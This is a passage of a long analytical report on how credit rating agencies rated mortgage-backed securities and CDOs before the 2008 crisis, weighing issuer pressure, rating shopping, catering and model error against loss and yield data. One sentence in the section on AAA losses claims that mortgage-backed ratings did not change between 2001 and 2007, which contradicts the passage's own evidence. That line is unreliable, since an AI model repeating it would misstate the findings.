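| Share of the deal rated AAA | 1.5–2% more | No significant difference |
| Yield spread on AAA tranches | 13% higher | 10% higher |
| Yield spread on lower-rated tranches | 10% higher | 17% higher |
| Later price fall on AAA tranches | 10 points more | No significant difference |
| Later price fall on lower-rated tranches | 11 points more | Still significantly more |

The yield results are the most robust. The weaker results for AAA tranches in the last column, which includes issuer fixed effects, are little evidence against the hypothesis. Countrywide, General Motors and Lehman were among the ten largest issuers every year, so if agencies always favoured them, the fixed effects would remove most of that favour along with everything else that set them apart.

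This evidence makes it hard to argue that ratings meant the same thing for every issuer. It's less clear that the agencies meant to favour anyone. Large lenders might have been better at hiding the faults in their loans, or the agencies' models might have missed a risk that was more common in large lenders' pools. He and colleagues controlled for many features of the deals, including their complexity, but saw less of the loan data than the agencies did. The yield gap shows that some investors suspected a difference, though they may not have known its cause.

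The timing somewhat favours the conflict-of-interest explanation. Frenkel's model alone would predict favours for regular clients in any year, since the market was about as concentrated in 2001 as in 2006. Favours that appear only in the boom are easier to explain if large clients mattered more once structured finance had become a major part of agencies' income. But lending standards also fell in those years, so careless or dishonest lenders would have had more faults to hide.

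Large issuers have other advantages besides the business they bring, so a more direct test is whether each agency was kinder to the issuers that brought it more business. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, made this comparison for asset-backed and mortgage-backed securities. They combined the ratings of all the tranches in a deal into a single measure and related it to the amount of securitisation business between the issuer and the agency. Agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, even after Efing and Hau controlled for issuer fixed effects and many measures of credit risk. The effect was larger for complex deals and during the credit boom. A lender that was good at hiding bad loans should have fooled all the agencies about equally, so this result is harder to explain without a conflict of interest.

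The pattern may extend to the ratings of banks. Jeon and Lovo describe a 2012 study by Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez, which found that agencies gave more favourable ratings to large banks and to banks likely to bring the agencies securities to rate. Large banks might deserve somewhat better ratings because governments are more likely to rescue them, but that doesn't explain why banks with more securities business should also get better ratings.

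### Threats to take business elsewhere

Issuers sometimes told agencies directly what they wanted. The Senate subcommittee's 2011 report on the financial crisis includes a message in which a UBS banker complained to S&P about a stricter method for rating mortgage securities. The banker warned that the stricter method would kill S&P's business in home-loan deals and might force UBS to use only Moody's and Fitch for its CDOs.

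Clients didn't need to make the threat openly. In an internal email of May 2004, also in the Senate report, an S&P employee wrote that the agency had just lost a large mortgage deal from the Japanese bank Mizuho to Moody's. S&P had required at least 10% more protection against losses than Moody's.

Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, described the same problem to the firm's board in October 2007. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes his complaint that some markets punish quality by giving business to whichever agency asks for the "lowest credit enhancement needed for the highest rating". Credit enhancement means protection against losses, including subordination.

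Suppose, in the fee example, that an agency earns $25,000 per period from other business and expects $60,000 from complex deals, so its future income is worth $127,500. It would refuse to inflate a rating for a small client offering $120,000. But if a client that brings 10% of its complex business offers the same fee and threatens to leave, refusing would cost the agency $9,000 in future income. That would leave it with $118,500, so it does better by inflating the rating. An agency with $50,000 of other income would still refuse, because its future income would be worth $156,000 even without that client. One client's threat is therefore enough only when an agency is already close to giving in.

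Losing business can also lead an agency to ease its standards for everyone, as S&P did in the commercial mortgage case that Baghai and Becker studied. That is closer to Bouvard and Levy's account than to Frenkel's, because a general easing benefits new clients as well as regular ones.

The messages show that issuers put pressure on agencies and that staff worried about losing deals, but not how often the pressure worked. An issuer may complain because a rating method really is too strict, and an agency may learn something from a rival's more lenient one. In the Mizuho case, S&P stood by its figures and lost the deal, but the employee who reported the loss argued that S&P would have to change its thinking to compete.

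## How mortgage-backed ratings changed between 2001 and 2007

If pressure from issuers lowered the agencies' standards, the effect should appear in subordination, the cushion that protects AAA tranches. The average cushion on subprime deals doubled between 2001 and 2007. That increase alone doesn't show that standards tightened, because the loans were also getting riskier and the larger cushion could still have been too small.

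### From loan files to a AAA rating

Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, describe how an agency decided the size of the cushion:

1. The agency took the data on each loan, including the borrower's credit score, the loan's size relative to the house's value, and whether the borrower had documented their income.
2. It simulated many possible paths for house prices and interest rates.
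3. For each path, a statistical model estimated how many borrowers would default or repay early, and how much the pool would lose.
4. The results formed a distribution of possible losses, from which the agency set the subordination for each rating. It allowed for other protection, such as bond insurance and "excess spread", the interest left over after the deal has paid its investors and its running costs.
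5. Analysts adjusted the result for things the model didn't cover, such as the quality of the lender and the reliability of its data.

The pool's estimated losses depended heavily on the house prices in step 2. In an invented example, a borrower owes $170,000 on a house worth $200,000, and foreclosure costs a fifth of the sale price. If house prices haven't changed, the sale brings in $160,000 after costs, and the lender loses 6% of the loan. If prices have fallen by 30%, it brings in $112,000 and the lender loses 34%. More borrowers also default when prices fall, because they can't escape by selling or refinancing. If 20% of borrowers default in the first case and 50% in the second, the pool loses about 1% in the first and 17% in the second. A 17% cushion is therefore much larger than needed if prices don't change, but only just enough if they fall by 30%.

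The agencies generally based their house-price forecasts on current conditions. Moody's model, for example, projected price growth from interest rates and recent price growth, so a boom tended to make the forecasts more optimistic.

An internal S&P email quoted by Ashcraft and colleagues casts doubt on Tillman's claim that investors could easily notice departures from the firm's published criteria. In the email, an employee wrote that it might be a stretch to say S&P followed its published methods, because its approach was "inherently flexible and subjective" while the written criteria were detailed and prescriptive.

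### Did protection keep up with risk?

Ashcraft and colleagues collected data on 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals issued from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90% of the total, and on the 12.1 million loans in them. Alt-A borrowers had better credit scores than subprime borrowers but often provided little proof of income. The table shows how the subprime deals changed.

| Average for subprime deals issued in | 2001 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
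|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordination below AAA | 9.9% | 16.5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Loans with little or no documentation | 25% | 37% | 42% | 46% | 45% |
| Interest-only loans | 0% | 11% | 28% | 21% | 16% |
| Debt relative to house value | 82% | 84% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| House-price growth over the previous year | 9% | 16% | 18% | 13% | 3% |

The cushion grew mostly before 2006, then stayed nearly constant while house-price growth slowed sharply. The average credit score did improve, from 611 in 2001 to 631 in 2007.

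To combine these changes into one measure of risk, Ashcraft and colleagues built a simple model that predicts how likely a loan is to be in serious default a year after the lender makes it. They estimated it separately for each half-year of deals, using only data from at least three months before that half-year began, so the prediction for a deal issued in early 2006 uses data only up to September 2005.

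They then related each deal's AAA subordination to its predicted default rate, controlling for excess spread, insurance and how concentrated the loans were in a few states. This let them track how much subordination the agencies required for a given level of risk.

The agencies became stricter from 2001 to the end of 2004, but between early 2005 and mid-2007, risk-adjusted subordination fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals. Both declines were large relative to actual subordination, which averaged about 18% for subprime and 7% for Alt-A over the whole period. A $1 billion subprime pool in mid-2007 could support about $130 million more in AAA securities than an equally risky pool in early 2005.

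Slower house-price growth explains about half of the decline, because it raised predicted defaults and the agencies did not require more subordination in response. Most of the rest came from riskier loans and from changes in how strongly the model linked loan features to default.

Mathis and colleagues report that, other things equal, the share of subprime RMBS rated AAA rose over about eight years. This is compatible with the table, which shows the raw AAA share falling from 90% to 80%, because that share should have fallen further as the loans became riskier. The two studies differ on timing. Ashcraft and colleagues find that the agencies were becoming stricter until the end of 2004, so their results support a loosening of standards late in the boom, but not a steady decline throughout it.

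### Separating lower standards from bad luck

Because a crash in house prices can make even carefully rated deals perform badly, Ashcraft and colleagues also compared deals issued in the same quarter, which went through the same crash. If the agencies had properly accounted for the loan data, deals with the same subordination should have performed about equally well, whatever kinds of loans they contained.

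For a given level of subordination, deals with a 10% higher predicted default rate had 8% to 15% more defaults in the first year. Deals with many low-documentation loans also did worse, even after Ashcraft and colleagues accounted for their higher predicted default rate. Both patterns also appeared in later defaults and realised losses and, for the most part, in rating downgrades.

Deals with many low-documentation loans had more early defaults in every year from 2001 to 2007, including years when mortgages performed well overall. Ashcraft and colleagues found this by repeating their test on each year's deals separately, to check whether the crash had hurt low-documentation borrowers more than others in a way nobody could have foreseen. The agencies could have seen the pattern in the data while they were still rating new deals.

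In almost every year, the simple model also explained more of the variation in early defaults than the agencies' subordination levels did. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it was designed to predict early defaults, while ratings concern losses over a security's whole life. Still, the agencies had all the same main variables and more information.

Comparisons within a quarter can show only that the agencies misjudged some deals relative to others. The evidence that standards fell across the market comes from the risk-adjusted trend, which is reliable only if the model fairly measures the risk visible at the time. Ashcraft and colleagues chose their model in 2010, when they already knew that the mortgage market had collapsed. They tried to limit the effect of hindsight by keeping the model simple and using only variables that the agencies also used. They also point out that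 other signs of rising risk, such as the share of borrowers who defaulted within months, were visible without any model.

Low-documentation loans are hard to assess because the agency has to rely on what borrowers say they earn. Their poor performance therefore fits Skreta and Veldkamp's prediction that ratings shopping inflates the ratings of opaque securities most. But shopping probably explains little of the fall in AAA subordination. At least two agencies rated nearly every deal, and they seldom disagreed about how much of it should be rated AAA. Ashcraft and colleagues also used the strictest published rating. The subprime deals with only one rating did perform unusually badly, but there were only about five of them, or 0.3% of the total.

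### What the official inquiries found

The SEC examined Fitch, Moody's and S&P under its new powers and concluded that they had struggled with the growing number and complexity of RMBS and CDOs. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, said the examiners had found serious shortcomings in disclosure, procedures for managing the rating process, and attention to conflicts of interest. He attributed these shortcomings primarily to the rapid growth in the agencies' work.

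At the peak, issuers brought out about 250 new deals a quarter in Ashcraft and colleagues' sample alone, or roughly four every working day. A typical subprime deal contained thousands of loans. In an email about RMBS ratings, quoted in the trade-press article *Rating agencies conflicts of interests revealed in SEC report*, an analyst complained that "we do not have the resources to support what we are doing now". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations compiled excerpts of similar complaints under the heading "Chronic Resource Shortages".

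The subcommittee spent more than a year investigating Moody's and S&P and reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents. Its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, criticises the agencies' inaccurate models and inadequate resources, but also stresses their competition for market share and pressure from banks. When the subcommittee released the report, its senior Republican, Tom Coburn, said that unresolved and often undisclosed conflicts of interest were at the heart of the financial crisis, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Unlike Cox's explanation, which suggests that firms couldn't keep up, Coburn's suggests that firms throughout the financial system had reasons not to be careful.

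Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings until retiring in 2005, gave evidence that bears on both explanations. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) lists weak SEC oversight among the reasons the agencies misjudged new mortgage products. Raiter also testified about a new version of LEVELS, S&P's model for estimating mortgage losses, that used more loans and a more recent default history. Ashcraft and colleagues report that S&P repeatedly delayed the update in 2004 and 2005 and never fully adopted it. Raiter argued that the new model would have required so much more protection that deals built on the worst loans would have become unprofitable.

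The agencies' own staff were publishing reports and circulating articles about the deterioration in lending, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Arturo Cifuentes, a former Moody's executive, told the subcommittee that even the mainstream press had reported evidence of fraud by 2004. By late February 2007, 22 subprime lenders had closed. Yet S&P issued more than 1,500 new RMBS ratings in the first week of July, the month the agencies began their mass downgrades.

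### How much AAA investors lost

The agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on RMBS and CDOs to junk, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Pagano and Volpin report that the value of AAA-rated RMBS, measured by the price of insuring them against default, fell by 70% between January 2007 and December 2008. From these facts alone, one would expect AAA investors to have lost most of their money.

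Mortgage-backed ratings did not change between 2001 and 2007. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) tracked payments on nearly all residential mortgage-backed securities issued up to 2008 without backing from a government-sponsored agency. By the end of 2013, AAA securities had lost an average of 2.3% of their original principal, or 2.2% in the more detailed breakdown. Subprime AAA securities, which had the worst reputation, had lost only 0.4%.

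The next table uses their totals to show why subprime did so well. The cushion is the share of each market's securities rated below AAA.

| Type of loan | Average cushion below AAA | Loss on all securities | Loss on AAA securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 5% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Alt-A | 9% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Subprime | 18% | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Alt-A and subprime deals lost about the same share of their value, but the subprime deals had twice the cushion against losses. The agencies therefore judged AAA tranches less accurately in Alt-A deals, where the borrowers looked safer. Subprime ratings below AAA failed badly. Securities with lower investment-grade ratings lost 51% of their principal, and the tranches that issuers repackaged into CDOs were mostly of this kind.

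A 2.2% loss is large for a AAA security. Moody's published table of expected losses put the ten-year loss on Aaa at 0.0055%, or $55 on a $1 million investment, compared with $22,000 at 2.2%. Even the 0.4% loss on subprime securities was more than 70 times what Moody's expected for Aaa, and the Alt-A loss was nearly twice the 3.35% it expected for BBB−.

Moody's figures are averages over good and bad decades, so a loss above the average in a severe crash doesn't by itself prove that the rating was wrong. But if AAA securities lose 2.2% in a decade with a crash like this one and nothing in any other decade, the average matches Moody's figure only when such crashes come about once every 4,000 years. For subprime AAA securities alone, they would have to come about once every 800 years, and the United States had gone through the Great Depression less than 80 years earlier.

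The ratings look even worse by S&P's standard, which is the likelihood of default. Ospina and Uhlig find that 28% of AAA mortgage securities had lost at least some principal, whereas Fitch's ten-year default rate for AAA corporate bonds was 0.19%. Most of these losses were small, but an investor who relied on S&P's definition expected almost no risk of any loss.

Ospina and Uhlig call the misrating of AAA securities "modest", partly because the agencies ranked securities fairly well. When they used the loan data to predict which securities would lose more than 10%, only 3% of AAA securities looked riskier than the average AA. They acknowledge that this is partly automatic, because tranches absorb losses in a set order. An agency could rank the tranches within every deal correctly and still give them all too high a grade.

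Ospina and Uhlig mainly dispute the view that bad ratings of residential mortgage-backed securities caused the global financial crisis. Total losses on these securities came to less than $350 billion, which they consider too little to explain a worldwide recession. They still cautiously agree that rating standards fell. Losses on AAA securities issued before 2003 were close to zero, but those issued from 2006 to 2008 lost nearly 5%. Later deals were more exposed to the fall in house prices, which explains some of the difference, but they still did worse when Ospina and Uhlig controlled for house prices in the states where each deal's borrowers lived.

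Realised losses also don't measure the harm done by uncertainty. An investor who had to sell in 2008 got the market price, regardless of how much borrowers later repaid. Investors who held on did much better, and AAA securities returned an average of between 2.4% and 3.3% a year.

### Honest error, too little effort or deliberate laxity

Honest error probably explains much of the size of the losses. Deven Sharma, S&P's president, told Congress in 2009 that the firm had used data going back to the Depression and assumed some decline in house prices, but far less than occurred. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, also thought a nationwide plunge in house prices unlikely in 2004, though it warned about losses on subprime loans, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Even the model that Ashcraft and colleagues built to judge the agencies predicted far too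 few defaults on the last deals. An agency that followed it would have required more subordination in 2006 but still have underestimated the losses.

Surprise can't explain why required subordination fell relative to risks that were already visible. Ashcraft and colleagues consider two innocent explanations. The agencies may have deliberately looked past short-term swings in house prices, as they say they do when rating companies. That would make them seem strict when prices were rising fast and lax when growth slowed, which is roughly what happened, but Ashcraft and colleagues found that standards fell even with house-price growth held constant. The agencies may instead have reacted slowly to past results, since ratings became stricter after many loans from 2001 and 2002 defaulted early, then looser after few loans from 2003 to 2005 did.

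Too little effort best explains how the agencies treated low-documentation loans. They underestimated the risk of these loans from 2001 onwards, well before fees peaked, and continued to do so for years although their own data would have revealed the error. This looks more like a failure to recheck their method than a favour to issuers during the boom. Staff complaints and the SEC's findings on workload also support this explanation. The agencies had high profit margins, so they could have afforded to do more. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model predicts this kind of neglect in a boom.

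The distinction matters for reform because an agency that stops inflating ratings for money may still rate securities inaccurately. stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* argues that removing the reward for inflated ratings gives agencies neither the ability nor the incentive to produce accurate ones. It uses the two years from July 2007, when the mortgage market had collapsed, to test how agencies perform without pressure from issuers.

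The case that the agencies were deliberately lax rests largely on timing and pressure from issuers. Standards fell during the period of peak issuance, as Mathis and colleagues' model predicts, and large issuers seem to have received better treatment in the same years. It is harder to explain why the agencies became stricter before 2005, when the market was already growing quickly. The model does allow a sudden change once complex products pass a certain share of an agency's income, but the mortgage data do not show that the agencies crossed such a threshold in 2005. Ashcraft and colleagues do not consider their results conclusive about incentives.

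S&P's managers may have delayed the new model out of neglect, because they didn't want to spend money improving a system that already earned plenty, or out of laxity, because they expected the new version to drive issuers to Moody's and Fitch. Raiter's prediction that it would have made the worst deals unprofitable makes the second explanation plausible, but doesn't establish why they delayed.

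## How collateralised debt obligations were rated

Most of the lower-rated tranches of subprime deals went into CDOs. Arrangers pooled these tranches, divided the pool into new tranches, and obtained AAA ratings for most of it. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012) say in *Lemons and CDOs* that this outlet for lower-rated tranches played a key role in the growth of asset-backed securities from 2004 to 2007.

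Benmelech and Dlugosz examined more than 500 such CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. The average one held about 150 securities with an average rating of A. Securities backed by home equity loans, which included subprime mortgages, made up 55% of the pool, other RMBS 15%, and tranches of other CDOs 19%. About three quarters of the pool dated from 2005 and 2006. Almost 80% of a typical CDO of this kind was rated AAA, which made sense only if its securities were unlikely to fail together.

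### Why errors grow at the second stage

In Coval and colleagues' simulation, a second-stage CDO pools 40 middle tranches, each of which absorbs losses between 6% and 12% of its own bond pool. The next table shows how the ratings change when one assumption is wrong.

| True value | Senior tranche, original pool | Middle tranche, original pool | Senior tranche, second-stage CDO | Middle tranche, second-stage CDO |
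|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed (5% of bonds default, correlation 0.2) | AAA | BBB− | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% default | AAA | B range | AAA | BBB− |
| 10% default | A range | CCC | AAA | Below the scale |
| 12.5% default | BBB range | CC | B range | Below the scale |
| Correlation 0.4 | A range | BB range | AAA | B range |
| Correlation 0.6 | BBB range | B range | AAA | C |

If the default rate rose from 5% to 7.5%, the bonds' own rating would fall only from BB+ to BB−. At 10%, the expected payoff to investors in the second-stage middle tranche would halve, while investors in the original senior tranche would lose only 0.01%.

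The first reason the error grows is that the original middle tranche is thin. It has about a 2% chance of losing money within five years. If 50% more of the bonds default, its risk rises to that of a rating in the B range, which on Fitch's default rates implies a chance of roughly 10% to 20%, five to ten times as high.

The second stage magnifies this larger error. Suppose a CDO holds 40 tranches, each with a 2% chance of failing completely, and its top class loses money only if at least seven fail. An agency that assumes failures are independent would expect the top class to lose money about once in 75,000 cases. If each tranche instead has a 4% chance of failing, the top class loses money about once in 1,000 cases, or 70 times as often. If the chance is 2% but the tranches always fail together, the top class loses money 2% of the time, or about 1,500 times as often as the agency expects.

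The simulation assumes that the original pools are independent, which makes the second-stage CDO look safer than it was. Real mortgage pools were not independent, because they contained loans from the same regions and years. An index of 20 BBB-rated subprime securities, the kind these CDOs held, fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

At least one agency knew its mortgage ratings depended on house prices. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a March 2007 conference call in which Fitch said its model assumed prices would keep rising by a few percent a year. Fitch said the model would "break down completely" if prices instead fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period, and that the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

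### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

Benmelech and Dlugosz counted 986 downgrades of structured securities by Moody's in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008. The downgrades in 2007 and 2008 affected 36,346 tranches, almost a third of them rated AAA. In November 2007 alone there were over 2,000 downgrades, and 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches, according to an earlier draft of their paper.

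The average downgrade of structured securities grew from 2.5 notches in 2006 to 5.6 in 2008. Corporate ratings had never moved like this. In 2002, Moody's downgraded about 30% of the corporate bonds it rated, but by only 1.8 notches on average. Benmelech and Dlugosz infer that the original structured ratings were inflated. The size of the downgrades is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because even a carefully rated thin tranche can go from safe to worthless once losses use up its cushion.

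CDOs backed by structured securities caused much of the damage to banks and insurers, accounting for $218 billion of the $520 billion in crisis-related write-downs that Benmelech and Dlugosz tabulate.

### The agency's model and the AAA share it granted

To decide how much of a CDO could be AAA, an agency first set the chance of failure it would accept. For a seven-year CDO, Fitch's was 0.08%. The agency then simulated defaults in the pool and found the level of losses that the pool would exceed with only that probability. If that level was 30%, the model supported a AAA tranche of up to 70% of the CDO.

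In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the AAA share that the rating model supported with the share that one leading agency granted to 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007. According to an earlier version of the paper (Griffin and Tang, 2009), the share granted was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model supported. The agency adjusted the share upwards in 84% of cases.

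The agency made the largest adjustments to the CDOs for which the model supported the smallest AAA shares. In the lowest fifth, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points to reach 69.4%. In the top fifth, the average adjustment was close to zero. CDOs with very different pools therefore ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

Agencies said that their committees also considered factors outside the model, such as the skill of the CDO's manager, insurance, and access to emergency cash. Griffin and Tang found that none of manager experience, insurance, cash facilities or extra collateral explained the adjustments. The model's figure explained over half of the variation.

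This benchmark leaves out part of the agency's analysis. Besides simulating defaults, the agency examined whether the pool's cash, including interest, would arrive in time to pay each tranche, and a favourable result could justify a larger AAA share. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) identifies the agency as S&P and reports that the earlier study found that excess spread did not explain the adjustments either. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades, although they should have held up as well as the others if the adjustments had reflected real protection.

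Griffin and Tang also found that the agency had not applied its own definition of AAA. Until the end of March 2007, just over 90% of AAA tranches met only the agency's default standard for AA, and 1.4% met the standard for AAA. From around 1 April 2007, most new CDOs met the AAA standard exactly. Using the looser standard had added only 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share, much less than the adjustments had. But because of the two combined, tranches sold as AAA would on average have earned a BBB under the agency's own rules.

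### The team that rated new deals and the team that monitored them

One group at the agency rated new CDOs and another monitored them afterwards. Both used the same model, but each entered its own estimates of the quality of a CDO's assets and how likely they were to default together. Only the first group had to win business from arrangers, who could go to another agency.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the estimates used by the group rating new deals with those used by the monitoring group, and found that the first group's were more favourable. If the first group had followed the monitoring group's procedures, 19.7% of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed a key rating test.

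Griffin and Tang report that the difference is explained neither by long gaps between the two reports, nor by the market's collapse in 2007, nor by the pool of assets having worsened before the second group assessed it. The pool could change because a CDO's manager often finished buying its assets after the rating. CDOs that had received the more favourable assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded later. An honest mistake in the shared model would have affected both groups alike, so comparing them provides some of the better evidence that pressure to win deals affected ratings.

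### Tranches with only one rating

If issuers were discarding unfavourable ratings, securities with only one published rating should have done worst. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on about 28,000 rated tranches that CDOs held as collateral. Among securities of the same type and age, those with one rating were 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. Those rated only by S&P did worst. For AAA tranches alone, the estimated effect of having one rating was large in one version of the test and statistically insignificant in another.

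Issuers had a reason to choose S&P because its model for CDOs backed by corporate debt assumed no correlation between defaults in different industries, so a deal needed less protection against losses to reach a given rating. When S&P updated its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on watch for a possible change of rating. Fourteen of those deals had ratings from S&P alone, and Mark Adelson, an analyst at Nomura Securities, thought this was probably because issuers had shopped for ratings.

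Issuers hiding unfavourable ratings can explain only a small part of the collapse. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, 6% of tranches had a single rating, while 86% had two or three. Fewer than 1% of the CDO tranches in the sample had only one. An issuer that published every agency's rating had not hidden any, although it might still have threatened to drop an agency during negotiations.

### Did the agencies match each other's leniency?

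Griffin and colleagues began with 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007. They distinguish shopping among honest ratings from "catering", in which an agency relaxes its standards to keep the business. If shopping alone explained the ratings, a CDO that had satisfied both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than one rated by only one of them.

The odds of a formal default were about a third as high for CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies as for those rated by both, after allowing for the CDOs' type, age and the interest rate that investors had demanded. This suggests that the second rating added little assurance. It doesn't show that a second rating made a CDO riskier, because the single-rated group was only 11% of the deals and may have differed in other ways.

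This seems to contradict Benmelech and Dlugosz, but they studied the securities inside CDOs, and only up to January 2008, before most of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves up to June 2010, and found the same pattern when they looked only at CDOs backed by structured securities.

Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, the agencies agreed on 96.3% by value. For 716 CDOs, Griffin and colleagues could also compare the agencies' assumptions, which differed much more. Estimates of the chance that the underlying assets would default differed by an average of 30%, and estimates of default correlation by 57%. Running both sets of assumptions through the same model produced AAA shares that differed by about 6 percentage points.

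Each agency exceeded its own model by more when the other's model was more lenient. When Moody's model supported a AAA share 10 percentage points larger than S&P's did, S&P went about 7 points further beyond its own model than it otherwise would have. When S&P's model was the more lenient by 10 points, Moody's went about 3.5 points further beyond its own. Two honest agencies could have reached the same grade if arrangers had kept every AAA tranche small enough for the stricter one, but neither agency would then have needed to exceed its own model.

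These figures don't prove that each agency was reacting to the other. If arrangers always asked for 75% AAA and S&P always agreed, S&P's adjustments would be largest when its own model was strictest, which is also when Moody's would tend to look lenient by comparison. S&P would still have been catering to arrangers, but not in response to Moody's. Griffin and colleagues partly address this possibility by controlling for the risk S&P's model assigned to each pool and for the interest rate investors demanded. Adding these two controls to those for the CDO's type and age reduces the estimate for S&P from about 9 points to 7.

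Later ratings are evidence against another possible explanation, that each agency knew something useful that its model left out. When S&P's adjustment was one standard deviation larger, the odds of a more severe S&P downgrade were roughly twice as high. For Moody's, the same difference went with odds 30% to 40% higher. S&P also tended to cut ratings further than Moody's did on the CDOs whose pools it had originally considered riskier. Once the agencies were no longer competing for the deals, they moved back towards their first assessments.

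Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the Moody's team that rated these CDOs, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker hired another agency instead and got the two AAA ratings the deal needed.

### Shopping, catering or model error

The CDO evidence favours catering over pure shopping. Catering explains why the agencies rated CDOs more generously than their own models implied, and why they gave the same grade despite using such different assumptions. Shopping mattered mainly as a threat, since an agency has no reason to loosen its standards unless the issuer can go elsewhere.

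Model error probably explains more of the losses. In *A Little Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, Luo, Tang and Wang (2016) estimate that with better correlation assumptions and adequate data, the models would have supported an AAA share 13% smaller on average. In *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, Barnett-Hart (2009) attributes the poor performance of 735 CDOs backed by structured securities primarily to low-quality housing-related collateral from 2006 and 2007.

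A rough calculation that ignores interest shows how much each problem mattered. Suppose a CDO held only lower investment-grade RMBS, which lost 51% of their principal.

| How the agency sets the AAA share | AAA share | Loss to AAA investors |
|---|---|---|
| As it did in practice | 75% | 35% |
| By its own model, with no adjustment | 63% | 22% |
| By a model with better correlation assumptions | 55% | 11% |

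Even the strictest agency would have given AAA ratings to securities that lost a tenth of their value, because the agencies had already overrated the RMBS in the pool. An agency that refused every request from an arranger would have spared investors about a third of the loss.

Error and catering to issuers are hard to separate completely, because a lenient model can itself attract business. In February 2005, ten months before S&P updated its criteria, analysts at Wachovia Securities called its zero-correlation assumption "outdated and implausible". Given that assumption, they were not surprised that S&P dominated the publicly rated part of the market.

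## Whether bond investors discounted the ratings

Wachovia's analysts published their doubts about S&P's CDO model more than two years before the mass downgrades, so investors could have distrusted a rating without inside information. Investors who acted on such doubts would have paid less for securities they thought overrated, and so earned a higher yield for the same rating. If they did, then among securities with the same rating, those with higher yields at issue should have performed worse later. Yields should also have been higher where investors had most reason to expect inflated ratings, for example on securities with only one published rating.

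Economists have long compared yields with ratings. *Ratings Versus Spreads as Indicators of Price Risk* (2019) describes how W. Braddock Hickman, later president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, studied bond defaults from 1912 to 1943. He sorted the bonds first by the agencies' ratings and then by a "market rating", which was a bond's yield minus the yield on a AAA bond of the same maturity.

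### Yields and later downgrades

Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, applied the test to 67,412 securities from 5,712 RMBS deals issued between 2003 and 2007. Adelino asked whether, among securities with the same rating, those with higher yield spreads over Treasury debt of similar maturity were more likely to be downgraded. The comparison controlled for each security's quarter of issue, expected life and type, but left out all information about the loans so that yields could reflect whatever investors knew about them.

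A deal typically had six or seven AAA classes, and those paid last had higher yields and were more likely to fail. Yields could therefore predict downgrades within a deal even if investors knew nothing about its loans. To avoid this, Adelino kept only the lowest-priority AAA class in each pool. The table compares a security at the 75th percentile of yields for its rating with one at the 25th. A downgrade means a fall of at least one full rating category, such as from AA to A.

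| Rating at issue | Downgraded by September 2008 | Extra chance of downgrade for the higher-yielding security |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 19.5% | 0.1 points (not significant) |
| AA | 48.4% | 2.8 points |
| A | 60.7% | 3.9 points |
| BBB | 68.7% | 6.3 points |
| BB | 84.9% | 5.8 points |

Investors in the lower tranches could tell some weak securities from strong ones, though not very well. A high-yielding BBB security was only about a tenth more likely to be downgraded than a low-yielding one. Yields predicted the worst outcomes better. About a quarter of BBB securities had fallen to CC or below, which Adelino counts as default, and high-yielding securities were 6.3 percentage points more likely to have done so than low-yielding ones.

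In a harder test, Adelino looked at cases where yields and ratings disagreed, comparing A-rated securities that had unusually high yields with BBB-rated securities from the same quarter that had unusually low yields. The agencies later downgraded the A-rated group more often, by 11 percentage points, or by 4 points after controlling for other differences between the securities. Between AAA and AA, ratings predicted downgrades better than yields did, except where the two disagreed most. Adelino acknowledges that choosing only cases of disagreement favours yields, but the result for A and BBB is still hard to explain if investors simply accepted the ratings.

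### Did AAA investors know anything?

A lack of data alone does not explain why AAA yields failed to predict downgrades. Nearly a fifth of the AAA securities had been downgraded, and AAA yields varied widely. Among AA securities, an extra percentage point of yield was associated with an increase of about 6 percentage points in the chance of downgrade. For AAA securities the estimate was 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. Adelino also used the yields on a deal's lower tranches to correct for errors in measuring its AAA yield, and still found no relationship.

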